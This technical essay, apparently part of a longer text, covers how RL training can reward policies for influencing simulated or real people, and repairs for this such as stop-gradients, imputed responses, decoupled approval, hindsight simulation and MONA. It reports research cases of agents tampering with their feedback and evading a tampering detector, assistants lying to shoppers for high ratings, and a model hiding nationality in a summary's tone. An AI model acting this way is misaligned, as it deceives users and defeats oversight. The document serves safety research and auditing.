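*World-model agents* learn a model of their environment and train a policy on sequences that the model generates. The best-known series is Dreamer, whose agents play video games and control simulated robots. These agents don't train against modelled people, but a developer who puts simulated people in a similar world model inherits Dreamer's estimator, which has changed from version to version.

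*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the first two versions of Dreamer. The original used only pathwise gradients, backpropagated through the sequence of model states and actions. DreamerV2 can mix pathwise and score-function gradients, but Hafner and colleagues used only score-function gradients for Atari games and only pathwise gradients for continuous control, because they found that these worked substantially better.

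*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3. The original version of the paper follows DreamerV2 in using score-function gradients for discrete actions and pathwise gradients for continuous ones. A revision in April 2024 uses the score-function estimator for both. An auditor therefore can't tell from the name "DreamerV3" which estimator a robot controller uses.

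*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. Training raises the log-probability of sampled actions that did at least as well as the critic predicted and lowers that of actions that did worse, ignoring the size of the difference. In the running example, actions equally far above and below 3 earn the same reward, so the update averages to zero at θ = 3, apart from a pull towards a frozen copy of the starting policy.

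| Agent | How the policy learns | Effect of detaching a simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (original) | Pathwise | Cuts inside the rollout, leaks through the critic |
| DreamerV2, continuous control | Pathwise | Cuts inside the rollout, leaks through the critic |
| DreamerV2, Atari | Score-function | None |
| DreamerV3, 2023, continuous actions | Pathwise | Cuts inside the rollout, leaks through the critic |
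| DreamerV3, 2023, discrete actions | Score-function | None |
| DreamerV3, 2024 revision | Score-function | None |
| Dreamer 4 | Log-probability, using only the sign of the advantage | None |

A developer who moved a project from the original Dreamer to Dreamer 4 could keep every stop-gradient and lose the cut completely.

The pathwise versions also leak gradient before the end of the rollout. DreamerV2 simulates 15 steps, and after each one its return gives 5% of the weight to the critic's prediction and 95% to the rest of the simulation. If it simulated both turns of the spreadsheet example with the person's view detached, the critic's prediction after the first turn would still contribute a slope of about 0.1, and training would end at θ = 1.1 instead of 1.

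A more basic difficulty is that the world model may have no separate part representing the person to detach. DreamerV2's world model compresses each image into a set of categorical variables whose meanings it learns during training. If a person appeared in the images, their reaction would probably be spread across many of these variables and mixed with everything else on the screen. To apply a stop-gradient to that person alone, the developer would first have to build a model with a separate component for them.

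### A predictor of human takeovers

*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes WHIRL, a system that trains a robot hand to pick up objects and open drawers while an operator stands by. The operator presses a pedal to take control when the robot is about to leave its workspace or drop something. WHIRL learns a world model that predicts the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step.

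Yin and colleagues want this last prediction to affect the policy, which is the opposite of a cut. They penalise actions that are likely to lead to a takeover, because operators usually step in before an outright failure. They put the takeover predictor directly into the policy's loss, with a weight of 0.4, and keep it out of the reward and the critic's training targets. Their reason is that the predictor mixes real danger with the operator's habits and attention. If it were part of the reward, the critic would carry those habits back to every earlier step, just as V(s) = 2s carries a later reaction back to the first edit. In the policy's loss, it affects one step at a time, and setting the weight to zero removes it.

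The paper's use of "detached" could mislead an auditor, because it means only that the policy's loss doesn't train the world model. The derivative of the takeover probability still passes through the model to the action, and without that derivative the penalty would have no effect. To cut this path, a developer would have to detach the action where it enters the predictor, or set the penalty's weight to zero.

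The operator can still affect the critic through the recorded training data, which includes takeovers, the operator's commands and the rewards that followed. This effect is limited because the critic's targets are computed as if the policy, not the operator, chooses the next action. But if the critic generalises from the operator's successful rescue to the policy's behaviour in the same position, it may overvalue actions that lead to a rescue.

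WHIRL succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and beat the best alternative on every task by at least 15 percentage points. On the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps by the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar system without the world model. When Yin and colleagues set the takeover weight to zero on two tasks, the robot needed the operator's help for longer. Each result comes from a single training run with one operator, who knew which method was running. Yin and colleagues argue for keeping the takeover predictor out of the critic, but they ran no experiment that put it into the reward.

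The design also depends on a reward that excludes the operator's opinion. The robot earns reward for completing the task, so a critic can learn from that reward without learning what pleases the operator. But if a budget assistant's reward includes the user's satisfaction, its critic will learn to predict that satisfaction from the rewards, even if the developers keep a satisfaction predictor out of the critic's targets.

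## Imposing the cut where detaching has no effect

Score-function updates and critics get information about the person only through the value of the reward. To cut the influence path, a developer therefore has to change that value so that the action being scored can't affect it through the person's response. The ways of doing this place different requirements on the simulator and the reward function, and some block less of the influence than a stop-gradient would.

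### Dropping the response from the reward

The simplest repair is to delete every reward term that depends only on the person's response. In the running example, this leaves −½(a − 1)². The average score-function update is then −(θ − 1), and training ends at θ = 1. The repair also works with a critic, as long as the developer fits the critic to the shortened reward.

If the reward is a sum f(a) + g(h), the result is exactly the cut gradient, because g(h) has no derivative when the response is held fixed. The update also becomes less noisy, with the variance of a single estimate falling from 9.75 to 3.75 at θ = 1 and σ = 1.

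Many rewards can't be split into a sum of separate terms. If an enthusiastic person makes more use of a recommendation, the reward may contain a product such as ah, and deleting that product would also remove part of the direct path. A reward model that takes a whole conversation and outputs one number is just as hard to split. The nearest equivalent to deleting a term is to give the model the conversation only up to and including the assistant's message, which works if it can score the message without the person's reply.

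Deleting the term also does not block the response's effect on anything else included in the reward, such as the assistant's second edit in the budget task.

### Scoring with the response to a default action

When the reward needs a response, the developer can supply one that the scored action did not cause. The *path-specific objectives* of Farquhar and colleagues are a general form of this idea. The developer picks a default action, works out how the delicate part of the state would have developed after it, and computes the reward of the real action with those values filled in. For a single turn, with the whole response treated as delicate, the procedure is:

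1. Run the modelled human on the default action and record the imputed response, h̄.
2. Sample an action a from the policy.
3. Compute the reward R(a, h̄).
4. Multiply it by the gradient of the log-probability of a, as usual.

In the running example, a default action of 1 gives h̄ = 2, so the reward is −½(a − 1)² + 2. The constant doesn't change the average update, which is −(θ − 1), so training ends at θ = 1. The repair also works for the choice between a plain and a flattering answer. If the plain answer is the default, neither answer earns any approval, so the reward is 1 for the plain answer and 0.6 for the flattering one. The average update on the flattering answer's logit is then −0.1, which equals the cut gradient.

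The imputed response must not depend on the scored action, even indirectly. Suppose a developer wants a realistic default and uses a milder version of the policy's own message, halfway between a and 1. The imputed response is then a + 1, which restores half of the influence, and training ends at θ = 2.

Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways of filling in the values:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would have happened under a trusted policy. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulator of the whole system.
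- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the person's state normally changes, such as interest in a topic fading slightly each day.
- A *fixed baseline* keeps the person's state as it was before the action. This is reasonable when the state would have changed little anyway.

The choice makes no difference in the running example because the response is a separate term in the reward. It matters when a term depends on both the action and the response. For example, if the reward is −½(a − 1)² + ah/8, a recommendation is worth more to an enthusiastic person.

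| Response used in the reward | Value | Training ends at θ = |
|---|---|---|
| The real response | 2a | 2 |
| Response to a default action of 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Enthusiasm before the message, assumed to be 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Response to a separate draw from the current policy | 2θ on average | 1.33 |

A pathwise estimator with a stop-gradient would also end at 1.33, so only the last row reproduces the cut gradient. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that the standard convergence results require an imputed value that doesn't depend on the current policy. A constant default meets this condition and makes the reward an ordinary function of the action, so training follows the gradient of a real objective and can't cycle as semi-gradient updates can. The drawback is that the reward then describes a slightly different person. In the second row, the reward scores recommendations as if the person's enthusiasm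 were 2, although the finished policy produces an average of 2.5.

### Defaults in longer conversations

In a multi-turn conversation, the default has to apply from the scored turn onwards. In the two-turn example, the assistant sets a figure in a spreadsheet, s = a, and the person opens it a turn later and responds with h = 2s. If the code imputes each turn separately, starting from the real spreadsheet, the second turn's response is still 2s, and training ends at θ = 1 + 2γ, as it does with no repair.

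To score the first edit correctly, the code must show the person the spreadsheet that the default edit would have produced, but compute the quality term from the real spreadsheet. If the assistant makes further edits in this simulated continuation, those edits must also be based on the imputed reply. Each scored turn therefore needs its own continuation. A fixed baseline takes less compute because the code can hold the person's state constant instead of simulating how it would have changed.

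A program can give the modelled person one spreadsheet and the reward function another, but an experiment with real people can't, because there is only one spreadsheet. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for this reason, experiments generally can't identify path-specific effects that span more than one step. A simulator can compute them, so this repair suits modelled humans better than real ones.

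### Tests of path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with three actions, in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river.

The standard agent barges and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed baseline, so it scores each action as if the person stayed put. The short path would then be blocked, so the agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1. On a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging, the standard agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. The corrected return served only to evaluate the agents, since the method is meant for cases where designers can't write one down.

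In another version, the path-specific agent took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes barged by accident and then took the short path, because the baseline now started with the person in the river. Its average return was 1.43, or 0.9 after the correction. A conversational policy with a fixed baseline would behave the same way. If one of its messages happened to change someone's attitude to debt, the next turn's baseline would start from the new attitude, and the policy would be free to exploit it.

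The second test is closer to training against a modelled human. A population of neural networks recommends articles to simulated users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see, so a recommender can get clicks by making its users more predictable. Every so often, the recommenders with the best scores replace those with the worst. Farquhar and colleagues used imputed user preferences in this score, so the experiment tests the repair on selection between policies instead of on gradient updates.

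Across 100 random seeds, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and the extra computation lengthened training by less than 15%. Users' loyalty to the platform, which the designers had chosen not to protect, changed about as much as before. Some drift in preferences remained. Even random recommendations caused some, because in this simulation any exposure to a topic increases interest in it.

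### Evaluating one action while taking another

A default action can also come from the policy itself, as in the last row of the table above. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed this version for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one of them, and the update scores the other, which Uesato and colleagues call the query. In the running example, the code is:

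```
a     = draw(normal(theta, sigma))    # the person responds to this action
k     = draw(normal(theta, sigma))    # the update scores this action
h     = human(a)
score = -0.5 * (k - 1)**2 + h
theta = theta + lr * grad(logprob(k, theta) * detach(score), theta)
```

Uesato and colleagues assume that the action taken shifts the feedback by the same amount whatever the query is. In the terms used here, the score is a sum D(k) + I(a), where D is the direct value of the query and I is the influence of the action taken. The average update is

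E[ (D(k) + I(a)) ∇log π(k) ] = E[ D(k) ∇log π(k) ] + E[ I(a) ] E[ ∇log π(k) ].

The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent. The second factor is zero because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero. The influence term therefore disappears from the average update, however large it is. Only the direct term is left, so in the running example the average update is −(θ − 1) and training ends at θ = 1.

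To illustrate the cancellation, let θ = 2 and σ = 1, and suppose each draw is either 1.5 or 2.5.

| Action taken | Action scored | Task term | Response | Score | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.125 | 5 | 3.875 | +1.94 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.125 | 5 | 4.875 | −2.44 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.125 | 3 | 1.875 | +0.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.125 | 3 | 2.875 | −1.44 |

Ordinary training produces only the first and last rows, whose updates average +0.25, so θ rises. Decoupled training produces all four rows equally often, so each scored action is paired with the high response as often as with the low one. The updates then average −0.25, and θ falls.

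The person's response still adds noise. At θ = 1 and σ = 1, a single decoupled estimate has a variance of 5.75, compared with 1.75 when the code imputes the response to a default action of 1. A critic can reduce this noise by predicting the score from the response. In ordinary training, a baseline must not use the response because the scored action caused it, but here a different action did. Subtracting an accurate prediction lowers the variance to 2.5.

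Scoring each attempt in a GRPO group with the response to the next one saves computation, because the attempts are already drawn, but it slightly penalises the policy for influence. This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which includes the response to the attempt being scored. With groups of eight, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the running example ends at θ = 0.71. Scoring the whole group with a single response to one extra draw avoids the problem, since the shared response cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean.

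### How decoupling compares with a stop-gradient

Decoupling does for sampled actions what a stop-gradient does for pathwise gradients. Both can be written with a two-copy function, in which one copy of the parameters produces the action that earns the direct reward and the other produces the action the person responds to. A stop-gradient uses the same noise for both copies, so each action is paired with the response it caused, whereas decoupling gives each copy its own noise.

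Decoupling makes no difference when the reward is a sum, but it can for other rewards. Suppose r = a²h and h = ca, with c constant. The stop-gradient holds h fixed and differentiates a², which gives 2ah = 2ca² on each trial and 2c(θ² + σ²) on average. The decoupled score is k² · ca. The average of k² is θ² + σ², whose derivative is 2θ, and the average response is cθ. The average update is therefore 2cθ², which differs from the stop-gradient's by 2cσ².

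| Average update for c = 1, θ = 1 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 6 | 3.03 |
| Stop-gradient | 4 | 2.02 |
| Decoupled | 2 | 2 |

Strictly speaking, decoupling implements the cut only when the two averages agree, as they do for sums, for the ah/8 reward above and in the limit of little policy randomness. Even when the averages differ, neither update includes credit for changing the response. A sampled word has no useful derivative, so for text the decoupled version is arguably the more natural definition of the cut.

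The assumption that influence shifts every score equally is a strong one, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that it holds in many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback for actions of the same kind in particular. For example, an assistant might persuade someone that forceful advice is a sign of expertise, and that person would then rate forceful messages more highly. The ah/8 reward has this structure, because enthusiasm raises the score of a strong push by more than that of a weak one. Decoupled training and training with a stop-gradient both end at 1.33 instead of 1. The policy gets no credit for creating the enthusiasm, but it still learns which actions score well with an enthusiastic person.

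A practical difficulty is scoring an action that nobody carried out. This is easy when the reward is a function in code, but a human or language-model rater would have to imagine what the unused message would have led to.

### Experiments with feedback an agent can change

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a platform described by Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). Most simulated environments send the reward to the agent through a channel that it can't touch. In REALab, the feedback is represented by physical objects in a 3D world. The distance between two blocks gives the current feedback value, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. Moving one of the blocks corrupts a single reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading.

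The blocks stand in for a human supervisor. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

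| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no importance correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

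The reference agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental bumps, and the decoupled policy gradient matches it. Comparing the decoupled policy gradient with the other approval-trained one is the fairest test of decoupling, since the two differ only in whether the scored action is the one taken. Each figure is an average of two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the supervisor is mistaken.

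Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering, the more obvious remedy. They trained a detector that caught nearly all tampering by a separate agent, then subtracted its output from the reward. An agent trained on this reward learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

Decoupling also did well on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in all of them, whereas the version that scored its own actions did so in only 35%.

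### Why decoupled Q-learning needs a correction

Decoupling can fail when the algorithm retains scores from earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions. The good action should get an approval of 1 and the tampering action 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score comes next. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate.

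The action taken and the action scored are independent at any given moment, but not over the whole run, because both follow the same changing preferences. While the agent prefers tampering, it usually takes the tampering action and usually asks about it too, so the inflated scores mostly go to that action. When the agent prefers the good action, it mostly receives honest, lower scores for that action, whose estimate falls until the preference flips back.

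The correction divides each action's learning rate by the probability of asking about it, so that actions the agent rarely asks about get larger updates. In 100 runs with random starting values, the corrected algorithm chose the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction this happened in 15% of runs, and without decoupling it never happened. The decoupled policy gradient did so in 95% of runs with no correction, because its influence term averages to zero under the current policy and it keeps no table of old scores.

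The same problem can affect any critic fitted to stored data. In the running example, suppose the variance of θ over training equals σ². The action taken and the action scored then have a correlation of one half across the stored trials, and a critic that receives only the scored action attributes half of the person's influence to that action. Discarding old data or giving the critic the person's response as a second input would prevent this.

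### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

Another approach keeps the person's influence on the reward but changes what they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that someone who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation is partly rating a prediction. For example, a shopper is pleased because they expect the television to be good, and the assistant can raise that expectation by lying. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, an evaluator gives feedback only after the simulated person has acted on the advice and a world model has generated the outcome.

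The outcome must not depend on what the assistant claimed. If the world model is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. Otherwise, if the assistant says a television has 8K resolution, the model might simulate a world in which it does, and the assistant would be rewarded for the claim.

Small Llama models learned to act as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing the customer. Each customer needed a particular feature but couldn't see which products had it. True utility was −1 for a purchase without the feature, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one. A Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, ratings stayed high and true utility rose to 0.18.

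Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a Llama-3-8B assistant with 200 real participants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
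| Scenarios with false product information | 80% | 0% |

People were about equally pleased with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. The participants chose from a few set questions and received pre-written replies, so the study provides little evidence about freer conversation. But the benefit did carry over from simulated customers to real ones.

This method makes only a partial cut. It removes the credit for raising someone's expectations but keeps the credit for changing what they do. This helps the assistant that warns about a ruinous loan, because a person who avoided the loan would rate the warning highly in hindsight. But the method is a poor fit if the designers want to protect the person's preferences, since someone whom the assistant has taught to want the wrong thing may be very happy to get it.

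In the running example, the result depends on how much enthusiasm remains after the outcome. If a fraction ρ remains, the reward is −½(a − 1)² + 2ρa and training ends at θ = 1 + 2ρ. The simulation also has to run far enough ahead for bad consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error from stopping after N steps, which is proportional to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards that vary by at most 1, the bound is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

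### Short credit windows with far-sighted approval

A policy can also influence a person early to get more reward later. A developer can remove the credit for this by not passing later rewards back to earlier actions, but that alone would make the policy short-sighted. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), compensates by adding an overseer's approval to each action's immediate reward. This approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without observing what the action leads to.

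In the two-turn spreadsheet example, the first edit now earns −½(a − 1)² plus the approval. If the overseer judges only the quality of the budget, training ends at θ = 1. If the overseer correctly predicts how pleased the person will be, the approval is 2a and training ends at θ = 3. In the original one-turn example, the method changes nothing because the person reacts within the step that earns the reward.

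Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards, but it keeps one on the current approval, so it can still gain by misleading the overseer. They name sycophancy as a problem the method can't solve. The REALab results are consistent with this. Training on approval with no credit for later steps reduced tampering from 78% to between 18% and 26%. The remaining tampering occurred when the agent came across a block on its way to the apples, and decoupling removed most of it.

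One of the *MONA* experiments is especially relevant to modelled humans. A language model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then uses only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept the application. In the training data, the correct decision always agrees with nationality but with cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to reveal the nationality through the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA-trained model didn't do this.

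Farquhar and colleagues then switched to computing the approval by giving the summary to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and scoring its decision. The hidden signal returned because the policy learned a tone that led the frozen model to the profitable answer. The frozen model played the same role as a modelled human, and freezing it did not prevent this. Computing approval by running a simulator on the action can therefore restore the influence path that the short window was meant to remove.

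This conflicts with hindsight simulation, which deliberately bases feedback on simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that foresight is safer for future, much more capable systems, and would use other methods to address sycophancy. The evidence from shopping assistants shows that foresight can go wrong when the rater is the person being influenced. Both can be true if the overseer is not the user and has better information. When a simulated user is the only rater, hindsight seems the better choice for short conversations, but its risks grow with the length of the task.

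The method also depends on good approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a gridworld from the original paper in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. According to the original project's published data, ordinary training led to this cheat in 91.5% of cases. With perfect approval, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned classifier. The best version also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original, so the result may be due more to too little training than to a flaw in learned approval.

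### Choosing a repair

If the modelled human is frozen and the reward function takes the response as a separate input, replacing the response with a fixed default is probably the best place to start. It is less noisy than decoupling in the running example, and it gives training a real objective. Decoupling is more attractive when no sensible default exists, as in open-ended conversation. Hindsight and far-sighted approval suit designers who have no reward apart from someone's judgement, but both methods need a second safeguard against influence within a single turn.

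| Repair | What it needs | Where influence can still earn credit | Running example ends at θ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the response from the reward | A reward that is a sum | Through later actions that depend on the response | 1 |
| Impute the response to a default action | A simulator that can run the default from the same point | Through a default that depends on the scored action, or that restarts each turn | 1 |
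| Decoupled approval | A way to score actions that nobody carried out | Through a critic fitted to old data | 1 |
| Hindsight simulation | A world model that ignores the assistant's claims | Through changes in what the person does or wants | 1 + 2ρ |
| Short credit window with approval | An overseer who judges actions without seeing their results | Within a single turn, and through the overseer | 3, or 1 if the person reacts a turn later and the overseer ignores it |

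## Testing whether a training run honours the cut

An auditor can find a stop-gradient or an imputed response in the code and still not know whether training rewards influence. The cut gradient holds the person's response fixed, so it can't depend on how the person would have reacted to a different action. To test this, the auditor can change how strongly the modelled human reacts, keep its response to the current action the same, and check whether the average update changes.

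### Changing how strongly the person reacts

In the running example, suppose θ = 1, so the average action is 1 and the average response is 2. Replace h = 2a with

h = 2 + c(a − 1).

The original person has c = 2. A person with c = 0 is equally enthusiastic whatever the assistant does. The average response is 2 for every c. At θ = 1, the total gradient is c and the cut gradient is 0, so any update that changes with c includes credit for influencing the person.

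| Average update at θ = 1, σ = 1 | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathwise, human model detached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, with or without a detach | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| REINFORCE, response to a default action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of a critic Q(a), refitted for each c | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Slope of a critic Q(a, h) with h detached, refitted for each c | 0 | 0.17 | −0.40 |

A single REINFORCE estimate has a variance of 1.75 + 2c², or 9.75 at c = 2, so the test needs only about a thousand trials to bring the standard error down to 0.1. In the first four rows, the increase in the average update per unit of c is the fraction of the influence that gets through. A large c makes small leaks easier to find. If only a tenth of the influence gets through, setting c to 20 moves the average update by 2, as much as a complete failure to block it does at c = 2.

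The critic in the last row, taken from the earlier discussion of unscaled inputs, splits the person's contribution arbitrarily between a and h. Its leak changes sign between c = 1 and c = 2 and is zero at c = 4/3. An auditor who tested only c = 4/3 would pass a faulty run, so the test needs several values of c.

The average response has to stay the same because the direct path can depend on it. If the reward contains a term such as ah/8, a more enthusiastic person makes the action more valuable, so the cut gradient should change. Even with the average fixed, a reward such as a²h can cause a false alarm, because a noisy policy tries actions on both sides of the average. At θ = 1 and σ = 1, the correct stop-gradient update rises by 2 per unit of c, and the uncut update rises by 4. With σ reduced to 0.1 for the test, they rise by 0.02 and 1.03, which are easy to tell apart.

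*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would have settled on different behaviour if its actions had produced different effects. For example, a profit-maximising firm would set a different price if its customers were more sensitive to price. The paper describes this kind of adaptation as a test that distinguishes goal-directed influence from influence that just happens.

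They also point out that a trained policy usually can't adapt, because its parameters no longer change. The training process does adapt, so the auditor has to change the modelled human before computing the updates. Giving a finished policy a more excitable user would show how it behaves with that user, but not what training rewarded.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* can't be applied in practice and doesn't define which variables count as the mechanisms an experimenter may change. Neither objection matters much for a simulated person, since the developers can choose c themselves and rerun the update as often as they like.

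### What a failure points to

The way the update changes helps to locate the leak.

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The update follows the person's sensitivity to one input but not to the others | A missed edge |
| The update follows the sensitivity to every input, and removing the stop-gradients changes nothing | A sampled action |
| The update stays the same at first and changes once the critic has learned from the new rewards | A critic |

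To find a missed edge, the auditor needs a separate setting for each input. In the version of the example where the person reads a message and looks at a spreadsheet, with s = a, the response can be written as 2 + c₁(a − 1) + c₂(s − 1). If the developer detached only the message, the average update at θ = 1 is c₂, whatever the value of c₁.

Using the same random draws for every value of c also helps. With a correct detach on a pathwise gradient, each trial's update is the same for every c. With a missing detach, raising c from 0 to 2 adds exactly 2 to each trial's update. With REINFORCE, the same change adds 2ε², which averages 2 but varies widely from trial to trial. If a failure persists after detaching the response but disappears after detaching the human model's input, the human model is probably sampling its response.

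A quick test can miss the leak if the policy follows the slope of a critic that learned from the original person. Immediately after the auditor changes c from 2 to 4, the average update is still 2 because the critic hasn't received any of the new rewards. It rises to 4 only after the critic is refitted. Kenton and colleagues describe the same structure in their analysis of actor-critic training, in which the actor responds to a change in the environment only through the critic. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the environment.

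The same applies to any other component that learned from people's reactions. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender with clicks predicted from a model of the user's original preferences. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train such a model on past user data. If those users had already reacted to recommendations, a change in how people react would change the predicted clicks and therefore the policy. The original diagram looks the same whether or not the training data has this dependence. The auditor therefore has to regenerate the evaluator's training data for each c and retrain it before comparing updates.

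An auditor can find a missing detach in pathwise code with a single trial by replacing the human model H(x) with H(x) + κ(x − ⊥(x)), where x is the model's input and ⊥ is the stop-gradient. The extra term is always zero but its derivative is κ, so every reward stays the same and any gradient leaking through the human model changes. This test can give false reassurance about REINFORCE, which always passes because it uses only the value of the reward. For sampled actions, the auditor has to change the human model's responses themselves.

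### Running the test on a language model

A simulated user that writes text has no setting for c, but if the user's contribution to the reward is a rating, the auditor can instead shuffle the ratings among several attempts at the same turn. This keeps the same set of ratings but breaks the link between each message and its rating.

In the choice between a plain and a flattering answer, the uncut update on the flattering answer's logit is +0.1. After shuffling, both answers receive an average approval of 0.4 and the update is −0.1, which is the cut gradient. A run that already honours the cut gives −0.1 with or without the shuffle. The shuffle should allow an attempt to keep its own rating by chance, because if every attempt had to receive another attempt's rating, subtracting the group's average would introduce a small penalty for influence.

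Text replies are harder to shuffle because the next turn would follow a reply to a message the assistant never sent. One alternative is to compare replies to the real message with replies to a fixed default message.

Reward scaling in ordinary training code can distort the comparison. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in each group, and many PPO implementations rescale rewards during training, so a change in the person's reactions can change the size of every update, including the part from the direct path. The auditor should hold these scaling factors fixed and leave the policy's parameters unchanged while collecting the estimates.

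A language model also has billions of parameters, and the difference between two noisy average updates will never be exactly zero. The auditor can measure the difference on two independent batches and take the inner product of the two measurements. On average, this product equals the squared length of the true difference, which is zero if nothing leaks.

### Unit tests for hidden incentives

Another test is to train a learner on a small problem that offers a forbidden way to score well, and see whether the learner uses it. Krueger and colleagues built two such problems in 2020 and called them unit tests. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner picks up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. Both problems test whether the learner responds to rewards for changing its own later circumstances, such as putting a user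 in a good mood now to earn a better rating next turn.

The first test is a prediction problem with two targets and no inputs. Both targets are random numbers with mean 0, and the loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0, and a learner passes if it predicts 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target has no variance at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the first target's variance from the next one. If that variance is more than 0.25, a learner that also optimises for future losses should predict just above 0.5 for the second target.

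The second is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Reward this round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect. If it cooperates, training has credited its actions with their effects on later rounds.

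Plain gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero passed the second. Q-learning with the same discount factor sometimes failed. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, it failed in 10, and the failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The failures required a contrived start, with one defection recorded in memory and cooperation as the initial state. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

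The cause was a correlation between past and present actions. If both previous actions had been equally likely, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −½, and the agent would have correctly preferred to defect. But the agent chose its preferred action 95% of the time, so it mostly defected after defecting and cooperated after cooperating. While it preferred cooperation, its rare defections earned about 0.45 on average, and the estimate for defecting rose until the agent switched. Its defections then mostly followed earlier defections and earned about −0.45 on average, so the estimate soon dropped back below the one for cooperating. Uesato and colleagues found the same kind of error in uncorrected decoupled Q-learning. An auditor therefore can't rely on a discount factor of zero in the code to show that a critic ignores later effects.

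### Newer behavioural tests

More recent tests use language models and longer tasks. To check whether nationality still affected decisions in their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including which decision counted as correct. The reward of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA-trained model's reward barely changed.

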